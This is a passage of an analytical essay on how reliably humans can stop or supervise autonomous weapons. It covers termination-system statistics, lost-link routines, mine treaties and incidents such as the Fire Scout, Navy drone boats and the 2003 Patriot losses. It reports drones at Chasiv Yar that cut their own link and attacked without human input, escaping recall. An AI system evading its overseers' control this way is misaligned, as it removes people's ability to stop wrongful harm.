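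Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers about 60 metres in that time. The officer's reaction time, the tracking data and the ground equipment all add to the delay, and planners have to allow for the total when they decide how close a vehicle may fly to a protected area.

### What 0.999 at 95% confidence means

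The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with a one-sided lower confidence bound of 95%. Roughly, a system with a true reliability below 0.999 should have no more than a one-in-twenty chance of producing evidence that meets this requirement.

Engineers could try to show this by testing alone. If a system works with probability 0.999, the probability that it works n times in a row is 0.999ⁿ. They need a run long enough for this to fall to 0.05:

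n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets a reliability target of 0.999. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740. A system that only just meets the target would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only one time in twenty. To have a nine-in-ten chance of doing so, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000.

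Destroying three thousand missiles to test the destruct system is impractical, so the Range Commanders Council considers the reliability requirement met if the system complies with the standard, which combines design rules, thorough testing of components and checks of the whole system before flight. Electronic components, for example, must work at temperatures from at least −34 to 71 degrees Celsius and undergo shock and vibration tests. An older federal rule for space launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sets the same reliability target and requires a statistically valid model that accounts for storage, transport, handling and maintenance.

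This is a reasonable way to build confidence, but 0.999 is a prediction that depends on good engineering rather than an observed failure rate, and it does not include the officer's attention or judgement. A manufacturer who claims the same figure for a drone's stop command after a hundred successful demonstrations has much weaker evidence, because a hundred trials without a failure support a reliability of only about 97% at the same level of confidence.

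### How MIL-STD-882E grades stop software

Reliability figures of this kind are harder to defend for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a relay wears out, but a faulty program fails every time it meets the conditions that trigger the fault. The US Department of Defense's general safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, therefore sets no reliability figure for software. It explains, in a passage quoted by the software company LDRA, that software is generally specific to its application and that engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware. The standard instead requires more analysis and testing of software that could do more harm. The directive on autonomous weapons includes the standard in the safety work it requires for them.

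Developers grade each software function on two scales. Severity measures the worst accident the function could contribute to. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in losses, and critical if, for example, it could cause a permanent partial disability. The control category measures how much control the software has over the hazard and what else could prevent the accident. Its top two levels are called "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but these terms describe the software's control over a hazard, not who selected a target. The two grades combine into an index, on which 1 requires the most work.

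| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they can leave out the code analysis.

Stop software is safety-critical under the standard's definitions even though it never fires anything, because they cover anything that developers use to reduce a hazard that could kill. It arguably belongs at index 1 if it is the only means of interrupting a wrongful attack, but it may count as redundant and drop to index 2 if a separate receiver can disarm the weapon even when the software has crashed. An independent stop can also lower the index of the targeting software, since it can prevent a targeting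 error from killing someone. A developer who claims a lower index on this basis ought to show that the stop is independent and does not share a processor, a power supply or a faulty library with the program it has to interrupt.

The Department of Defense also ranks ways of reducing a hazard from most to least effective: designing it out, changing the design to make it less likely or less severe, adding engineered features that interrupt an accident, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. An operator's stop command is an engineered feature, so it ranks below a gun mount that physically cannot point at the crew's own camp. The command also usually works only if a warning reaches the operator and the operator responds as trained, so it depends on the two least effective methods.

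None of this forbids a weapon with a poor stop. If developers skip the required software work, the programme has to assign the hazard a risk level, and an official with the right authority has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users also has to agree. Individual organisations can be stricter. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for the service's Arnold test complex, treats the standard's "serious" risks as high ones.

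### From the test range to combat

Most of the range's engineering would work just as well on a fielded weapon, including a stop receiver with its own battery, a command path that bypasses the mission computer, and a check of the whole chain before launch. The Range Commanders Council's rules for termination software would be useful there too. They forbid hidden features and backdoors, require independent reviewers to verify the code, and make developers repeat the process after any change. Developers must also consider what happens if a single bit flips in memory, or if a processor keeps reading the same old data. An armed drone that receives new software every few weeks would need the same checks, done much faster.

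Weight and price are obstacles to backups on small platforms. Duplicate receivers and batteries add little to the cost of a large missile but might take up much of the payload of a drone that a soldier can carry. Even on the ranges, safety staff can approve a small vehicle's system without physically separate backups, case by case. A cheap attack drone is therefore likely to have one radio and one battery, and its stop command will fail if either of them does.

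The conditions on a test range are much harder to reproduce in combat. Range staff can clear people from the area where a terminated vehicle might fall, so a wreck is usually a safe state. Soldiers fighting over a town cannot clear the area. The range also has equipment tracking the vehicle and an officer with few other duties, while a drone crew may be under fire and have only the picture from the drone's own camera. American ranges commonly use three published radio frequencies for termination. This works among people who coordinate with one another, but in combat an enemy would know which frequencies to jam.

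A false termination on a test range destroys a test vehicle and wastes some money, provided the debris lands where planners expected, but in combat it could remove a unit's protection during an attack. This is a good reason to give fielded weapons milder, reversible stops and to reserve destruction for cases such as a munition about to hit the wrong place.

Another advantage of milder stops is that crews can practise them without losing the platform. Giving a hundred vehicles thirty hold-fire orders each would provide 3,000 trials, slightly more than are statistically required. The result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials. Three thousand successes on a quiet training ground would show that the receiver and the software work, but not how well the order works under jamming or when the operator is exhausted.

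## What a platform does when contact is lost

When an operator's order cannot reach a platform, its next action depends on instructions people stored in it beforehand. Some of these are limits that apply throughout the mission, whether or not the radio works. The rest form the lost-link routine, which starts only when communication with the operator fails.

### Limits that work without an operator

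A time-out ends the platform's permission to attack, or the whole mission, after a set period. It is probably the most dependable limit because it needs only an onboard clock.

A geographic boundary, or geofence, keeps the platform from flying or firing outside a chosen area. It works only if the platform can determine its position accurately, and an enemy who jams the control link may jam satellite navigation too. Ukrainian troops found that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Anduril, struggled against Russian jamming of this kind, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows. If it grows by one metre per second, the drone may be 600 metres from its calculated position after ten minutes, and a boundary 500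 metres short of a village no longer protects it. Designers can make the permitted area shrink as the uncertainty grows, until the drone is no longer allowed to attack anywhere.

A cap on engagements limits how many times the platform may use force. A one-way drone has a cap of one, since it destroys itself in the attack. But ten of these drones can make ten attacks, and they cannot keep to a lower combined cap unless they can communicate with each other.

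None of these limits can detect a mistake. A one-hour time-out ends a loitering munition's search even if the munition has just found the right tank, and it does not prevent a mistaken attack on a bus a minute earlier.

Other limits make the weapon itself harmless. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international agreement on landmines and similar devices, defines three. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition, and a self-neutralisation mechanism automatically makes it inoperable. A self-deactivating munition becomes inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. Self-deactivation is a good backup because nothing has to switch on at the right moment.

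### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

States first wrote such limits into a treaty in 1907, in *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*. It deals with mines that explode when any ship touches them, military or civilian. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

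The rule for unanchored mines is in effect a lost-link rule, because its one-hour limit starts when human control ends, not when the mine enters the water. Some loitering munitions today could search for longer than an hour.

Hague Convention VIII, the 1907 treaty on sea mines, had large gaps. It applied only if every country fighting in a war was a party, and countries whose mines did not yet meet its requirements only had to convert them "as soon as possible". It also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. A historical study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but concludes that it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

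*Amended Protocol II* sets stricter rules for mines on land. It came into force in December 1998 and had 106 parties by mid-2025 according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Aircraft, artillery and missiles may scatter anti-personnel mines only if the mines meet the self-destruction and self-deactivation standards in the protocol's Technical Annex. As usually cited, the annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days.

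The second figure covers both mechanisms together. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup may therefore fail in at most 10 of the 1,000 surviving mines, or one in 100:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A more reliable self-destruction mechanism permits a higher failure rate in the backup. If only 5% of the mines survive the first month, the backup is allowed to fail in up to 2% of those.

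Using two mechanisms also makes the requirement easier to test. By the same arithmetic as for flight termination systems, testing directly for a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, at 95% confidence. Showing that one mechanism fails at most 10% of the time takes 29 such trials, and showing that the other fails at most 1% of the time takes 299. But testers can multiply the two failure rates only if a mine whose self-destruction mechanism has failed is no more likely than any other to have a faulty backup. Cold weather might break this assumption if it stopped the self-destruction mechanism and also made the battery last longer.

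Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand may leave out both mechanisms if they mark and fence the area, monitor it, and clear the mines before abandoning it. The protocol therefore allows human supervision to replace automatic limits for these mines, but it requires automatic limits for scattered anti-personnel mines because there may be nobody to supervise them. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

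The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that find their own targets. Under its *definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), reproduced on the British government's legislation website, a munition is exempt if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

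The treaties are useful precedents because they show that states have accepted measurable limits on how long a weapon may stay dangerous without supervision, but they don't directly cover a drone that flies around looking for tanks. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that lands by a road and waits for a truck might well meet that definition, but one that stays in the air would not.

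### The steps of a lost-link routine

Lost-link routines differ between platforms, but a typical one for an armed drone might work like this:

1. The control station sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the drone counts the seconds since the last valid one.
2. If the silence is brief, the drone carries on, since a hill or a sharp turn can interrupt a radio link for a moment.
3. Once the silence passes a threshold, the drone tries to restore contact by changing frequency, climbing, or listening for a second control station.
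4. The drone applies the rule its commander set for the weapon, such as holding fire.
5. The software checks the drone's position, fuel and condition, because these determine which movements are still possible.
6. The drone loiters, returns, lands or continues along its route.
7. If contact has not returned by a deadline, usually one that leaves enough fuel for the last manoeuvre, the drone goes to its final safe state.
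8. If contact does return, the drone reports its condition and waits for a new order before it attacks anything.

The threshold for treating contact as lost is a compromise. A longer threshold lets the platform travel farther out of contact. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres in two seconds and 1.5 kilometres in sixty. If the threshold is too short, ordinary radio trouble will keep interrupting the mission, and crews will be tempted to lengthen the threshold or switch off the lost-contact routine.

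Each movement also has a weakness. Loitering gives the link time to recover but uses fuel and may keep the drone within range of enemy guns. Returning requires a safe route and reliable position data, and may lead the enemy to the crew. Landing allows whoever finds the drone first to take it. Continuing is often sensible for an unarmed drone that is photographing a planned route. Whether an armed drone continues its flight, its attack or both matters a great deal, so designers should choose the weapon rule in step 4 separately from the movement in step 6.

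### The Fire Scout that flew on

A platform that loses contact may not follow its lost-link routine. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter with a gross weight of 3,150 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, FlightGlobal reported. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base, but it flew 23 miles north-west into restricted airspace near Washington. Operators took about 30 minutes to regain control, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

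Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) describes a different routine, in which the helicopter was supposed to circle. The account that it was supposed to return is better supported, because AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman saying so.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly for the failure to follow the routine. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives the cause as a software error combined with an unfortunate action by a user. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Navy also attributed the loss of control to a "software issue". If the same defect caused both failures, the backup had the same weakness as the primary system. Test ranges avoid this by giving flight termination a path that bypasses the flight computer.

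The operator ended the flight by switching to a spare control station, which restored control. The helicopter could therefore still receive orders even though its lost-link routine had failed. The previous September, the US Air Force had lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan and had to bring it down.

### The drone-boat failures of 2025

Stopping automatically can also be dangerous, as the US Navy found in May 2025 during an exercise with 30 drone boats. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* More than a dozen boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's summary of the same report. This left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, even though idling seems a reasonable fail-safe for a boat that cannot process its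 orders. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril, whose Lattice software controlled the boats, said several were towed because of a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. The company also argued that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. That is fair, but the automatic stop turned a software fault into a hazard for other vessels.

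In a separate test off California that July, a drone boat stalled. While officials worked on a software problem, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. The stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair from Saronic and the other a GARC, a small craft from BlackSea Technologies, according to The Maritime Executive. An idle boat is in a safe state only if the boats around it can detect and avoid it, which in a fleet depends partly on the other boats' software.

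On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a GARC drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with a safety lock keeping the drone's autonomy software off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The software was programmed to keep the drone at least 80 metres from all other objects, which it could hardly do under tow. The drone swerved, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his boat between them, and a third pulled the man out without serious injury.

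In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy attributed the accident to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Navy spokespeople did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

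The 80-metre rule was a safety limit that made sense on the open sea. It became dangerous because the software started in a situation its designers had apparently not planned for. The captain, who was in the most danger, also had no way to take over the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

### Why jamming leads to more autonomy

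A safety engineer sees the loss of a communications link as a good reason for a weapon to stop, but an army that loses links every day will want weapons that can continue without one.

Horowitz told Schneider that Russian forces were constantly jamming the Ukrainian pilots of one-way attack drones. Anduril, which sells autonomous systems and so has an interest in the claim, says that electronic warfare early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. At that rate, a unit would need about seven to ten drones for each hit, which is a clear reason to want drones that can finish an attack by themselves. Horowitz calls this ability "an absolute necessity" for militaries fighting under heavy jamming.

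Some drones instead keep the pilot in control by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which can stretch for kilometres and is unaffected by radio jamming. The pilot can then see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. But the cable limits the drone's range, and the drone still needs a lost-link routine in case something cuts the cable.

Militaries have continued to move towards onboard autonomy. AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, partly because they expect adversaries to operate without one.

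In a reported Ukrainian test around the middle of 2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human input into the final decision, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The test became public only in June 2026. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the drones killed at least two soldiers and quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

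The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established, but it seems safer to call them reported. Ukraine's official position is only weak evidence against the claim. The government says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, according to Small Wars Journal. That position is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian drones Horowitz describes, which continue to a target after losing their data link in the last kilometre.

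If the report is accurate, the drones broke contact themselves as a planned stage of the attack, rather than losing it to a Russian jammer. A routine that stops the weapon when contact is lost would therefore have made the test impossible. A limit of one engagement per drone would still have allowed ten attacks, and nobody could have called off the other nine after seeing the first go wrong.

### Three policies for a jammed weapon

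Lawmakers and diplomats have begun to address the problem. The HALO Act in the United States has a rule for degraded communications, and the United Nations draft text has a clause on deactivation. A commander who expects jamming can choose from roughly three policies.

| Policy after the link fails | Risk to civilians | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attack | Lowest, though a live warhead may still come down somewhere | The enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer |
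| Finish only the target already chosen | Moderate: people may arrive near the target, or the software may switch to a similar object | The weapon is useless if jamming starts before anyone has chosen a target |
| Continue searching | Highest, and it grows with the time and area of the search | Lowest loss to jamming, but the weapon may hit decoys or friendly forces |

Stopping when contact is lost is the only policy that preserves the purpose of a recall, but it would interrupt many missions where jamming is routine. It may also encourage an enemy who knows the rule to place jammers wherever they are likely to stop attacking drones, including in towns.

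If contact is lost in the last stage of an attack, letting the drone continue to the target its pilot chose is a reasonable compromise. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the final kilometre in about 36 seconds, so the pilot's assessment has little time to go out of date. The policy depends on the software tracking the same object throughout. If a tank drives behind a barn and the software picks up a different vehicle on the other side, the drone has started to choose its own target. Designers can prevent this by making the drone abort if it loses sight of the target for more than a second or two, but some tanks will escape as a result.

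A platform that loses contact can defensibly keep searching only if the commander could have justified launching it without being able to recall it. Even then, the search needs a short time limit and a boundary that works without satellite navigation, because no other limits remain once the link fails.

A Russian attack in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the last two policies apart. Operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and forensic analysis found no link to a human operator, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. But they also seem to have chosen the place, and the flight path was the immediate cause of the deaths. A drone that continues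 only to the target its pilot selected could also hit a building on the way. With a working link, a pilot might have seen the building and steered away.

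## Why a stop can come too late

A stop command can work exactly as designed and still arrive after the damage. How much damage depends on how fast the weapon attacks and how long the stop takes:

harm before the stop = rate of engagement × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act)

Suppose a gun that fires 75 rounds a second, roughly the rate usually quoted for the Phalanx, opens fire on the wrong target. The operator takes 1.2 seconds to notice and 1.3 to decide, the order takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the gun takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In those three seconds it fires 225 rounds. A faster radio would hardly help, since transmission accounts for fewer than eight of them. Even if the operator reacted instantly and the only delay were the 250 milliseconds that test ranges accept, the gun would fire about 19 rounds.

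The formula measures what happens after a mistake has begun. To prevent the first wrongful shot, the crew needs a warning of what the weapon is about to do that is longer than the time they take to stop it. A crew that needs 15 seconds can stop a loitering munition that circles for 60 seconds after marking its target, but not one that dives after 5 seconds.

The rates and delays in this table are illustrative.

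| Weapon | Rate | Total delay | Expected harm before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gun | 75 rounds a second | 3 seconds | 225 rounds |
| Missile battery | One launch every 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 1.5 launches |
| Group of loitering munitions | One attack every 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 0.025 attacks |

Someone who sees one of the munitions make a mistake can usually prevent a second mistake. The gun's operator cannot usefully supervise individual bursts, so the decisions that matter are when to switch on the automatic mode and where the gun can point. A missile crew falls between these two cases. It may have a minute's warning before a launch, but that may not be enough. In 2003 an American crew had about that long and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

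### The Patriot losses of 2003

That crew was operating Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later examined the 2003 losses for the Army.

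Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

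Several faults combined to produce that picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's crew did not know that its identification system had a fault, probably in the power supply. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

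The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew probably needed only to wait, not to override the system, but they had no reason to think waiting was safe and good reason to fear it might kill them. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and had not been negligent.

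On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's published summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But both batteries used the same type of system, which could misread the same signals in the same way, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

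In Central Command's version, the command centre ordered the launch, but Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley also attributes the supposed missile to electromagnetic interference and believes that the interceptor found no missile and used its own seeker to home in on the jet.

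Patriot crews can abort an interceptor in flight. According to Hawley's personal account, which is not an official finding, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considers the board's reasoning hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. If they didn't know, that would explain why nobody used the abort command.

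In both cases, the people who could have stopped the attack believed the system was right. Their equipment could have carried a stop order in time, but they saw no sign of a mistake, so the formula's time to notice was longer than the time available.

The rarity of real attacks also made Patriot's alarms seem more reliable than they were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. The two wrongful engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. When hostile missiles are this rare, a good share of the alarms are false even if the rate of false alarms is very low.

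The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control. According to lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the crews' simulators also did not train them for false targets.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

Some accidents are over before even a well-informed operator could act. On 12 October 2007, South African troops were training with eight twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft guns at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Defence minister Lekota described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). The guns stood 20 metres apart, and their crews had set them to manual, aimed them at ground targets and clamped the barrels. The gun at the far right of the line jammed, and technicians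 repaired it while the others carried on. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

Accounts of the burst differ. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says it lasted one-eighth of a second, which would mean at least 120 rounds a second, a rate that is hard to believe for a gun this size. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. The day after the accident, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reported that an officer tried to stop a computerised gun as it fired hundreds of shells. The minister's later figures do not support that account. On any of his figures, a stop with a three-second delay would have come after the burst ended.

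The evidence points to a broken part, not the robot gun running amok that press stories like that one suggested. A military board of inquiry found that the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had failed (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

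The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, which limit how far it can turn and would also have cut its power. The dispute is difficult to settle from ministers' summaries. An opposition party was still demanding the full report under Lekota's successor, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. Mechanical failure is the best-supported cause, but it is unclear whether a simple precaution would have contained it.

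The gun was not selecting targets, so this was not an accident with an autonomous weapon system. It is relevant because the gun's computerised safety boundaries applied only in electric mode, and in manual mode the crew depended on the clamp. An end-stop would have acted without the delay of someone noticing a problem, deciding to stop the gun and transmitting a command.

### Why people agree with the machine

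Psychologists call the Patriot crews' error automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as those crews did, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly obscured picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

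Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to an algorithm than no familiarity does.

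Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, since people should accept good advice. The participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they did barely better than guessing on their own. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5.

The researchers ran that survey in 2022 and repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had attended university. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. (The text gives lower rates for both groups, but a similar ratio.) The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers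 described the source as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% otherwise), while the description made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and knowledge of AI may explain this. This is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. They might have resisted it because they could recognise the aircraft, rather than because they had been taught to be careful with algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

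Neither experiment resembles a night shift in a missile battery. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish theirs, and they knew a decision was coming in every round. After the 2003 losses, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer, based on decades of automation research, is pessimistic. Sustained monitoring is hard mental work, a long run without errors makes people complacent, and operators who have been watching rather than controlling are slower to detect a problem and take over.

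Better software may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a classifier is wrong once in 100 cases and its supervisor catches half of the errors, five wrongful attacks get through in every 1,000 cases. If an improved version is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the bored supervisor catches only a tenth of its errors, an average of 0.9 get through. The improved version is much safer, but almost all of the safety comes from the classifier, so a military would be wrong to describe the supervisor as its main safeguard.

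Telling crews to distrust the machine does not solve the problem either. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Crews need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder than trusting or distrusting it in general.

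### How many platforms one person can supervise

So far each crew has had one system to watch. Militaries hope that one person will supervise many drones, and a simple formula, called fan-out, estimates how many:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a platform can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the platform's situation and give it new instructions. If a drone can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others like it before returning, and so can manage five drones in all (60/15 + 1).

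This number is closer to an upper limit than a safe staffing level. It assumes that the drones need attention at evenly spaced times and that the operator loses no time switching between them. If recalling what each drone was doing takes another five seconds, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the operator can handle only four drones. If combat also cuts neglect time to 20 seconds, the number falls to two.

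Fan-out also measures whether someone can keep the drones working, which is easier than catching a wrongful attack. With five drones, the operator looks at each one for 15 seconds in every 75. Suppose a drone shows its chosen target for ten seconds before attacking, at a random moment and without an alarm. The operator will see the target only a third of the time ((15 + 10)/75), and sometimes too briefly to be useful. At least two in three attacks therefore go ahead without anyone having looked at the target. An alarm would help, but the operator would have to abandon another drone to respond, and would still need time to understand what the new one was showing.

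In a swarm, the operator's veto covers only a small part of the attack. If fifty drones choose targets and attack over the course of one minute, an operator who needs 15 seconds per target can assess four. The other 46 drones wait if each attack requires approval, but attack if the operator has only a veto. Assessing every target would take 13 operators, even with the work divided evenly. Giving one person a longer list to approve does not solve the problem if they spend only a few seconds on each target.

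A single order that stops the whole swarm takes no longer to send than an order to one drone. It is especially useful when the drones share the same software, because a mistake by one suggests that the others may make it too. But if the operator needs 15 seconds to react to the first bad strike, 12 or 13 of the fifty drones will already have attacked. The order also cancels legitimate attacks, so the operator will want to be sure before giving it, which takes more time. And if the drones have cut their own communications, as drones reportedly did at Chasiv Yar, the order cannot reach them.

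### Ways to restore useful time

Militaries can reasonably argue that they control most of these numbers. For example, they can release the fifty drones in waves of four a minute so that one operator can assess every target. The attack then takes more than twelve minutes, however, which gives the enemy time to react. The evidence for such measures is uneven.

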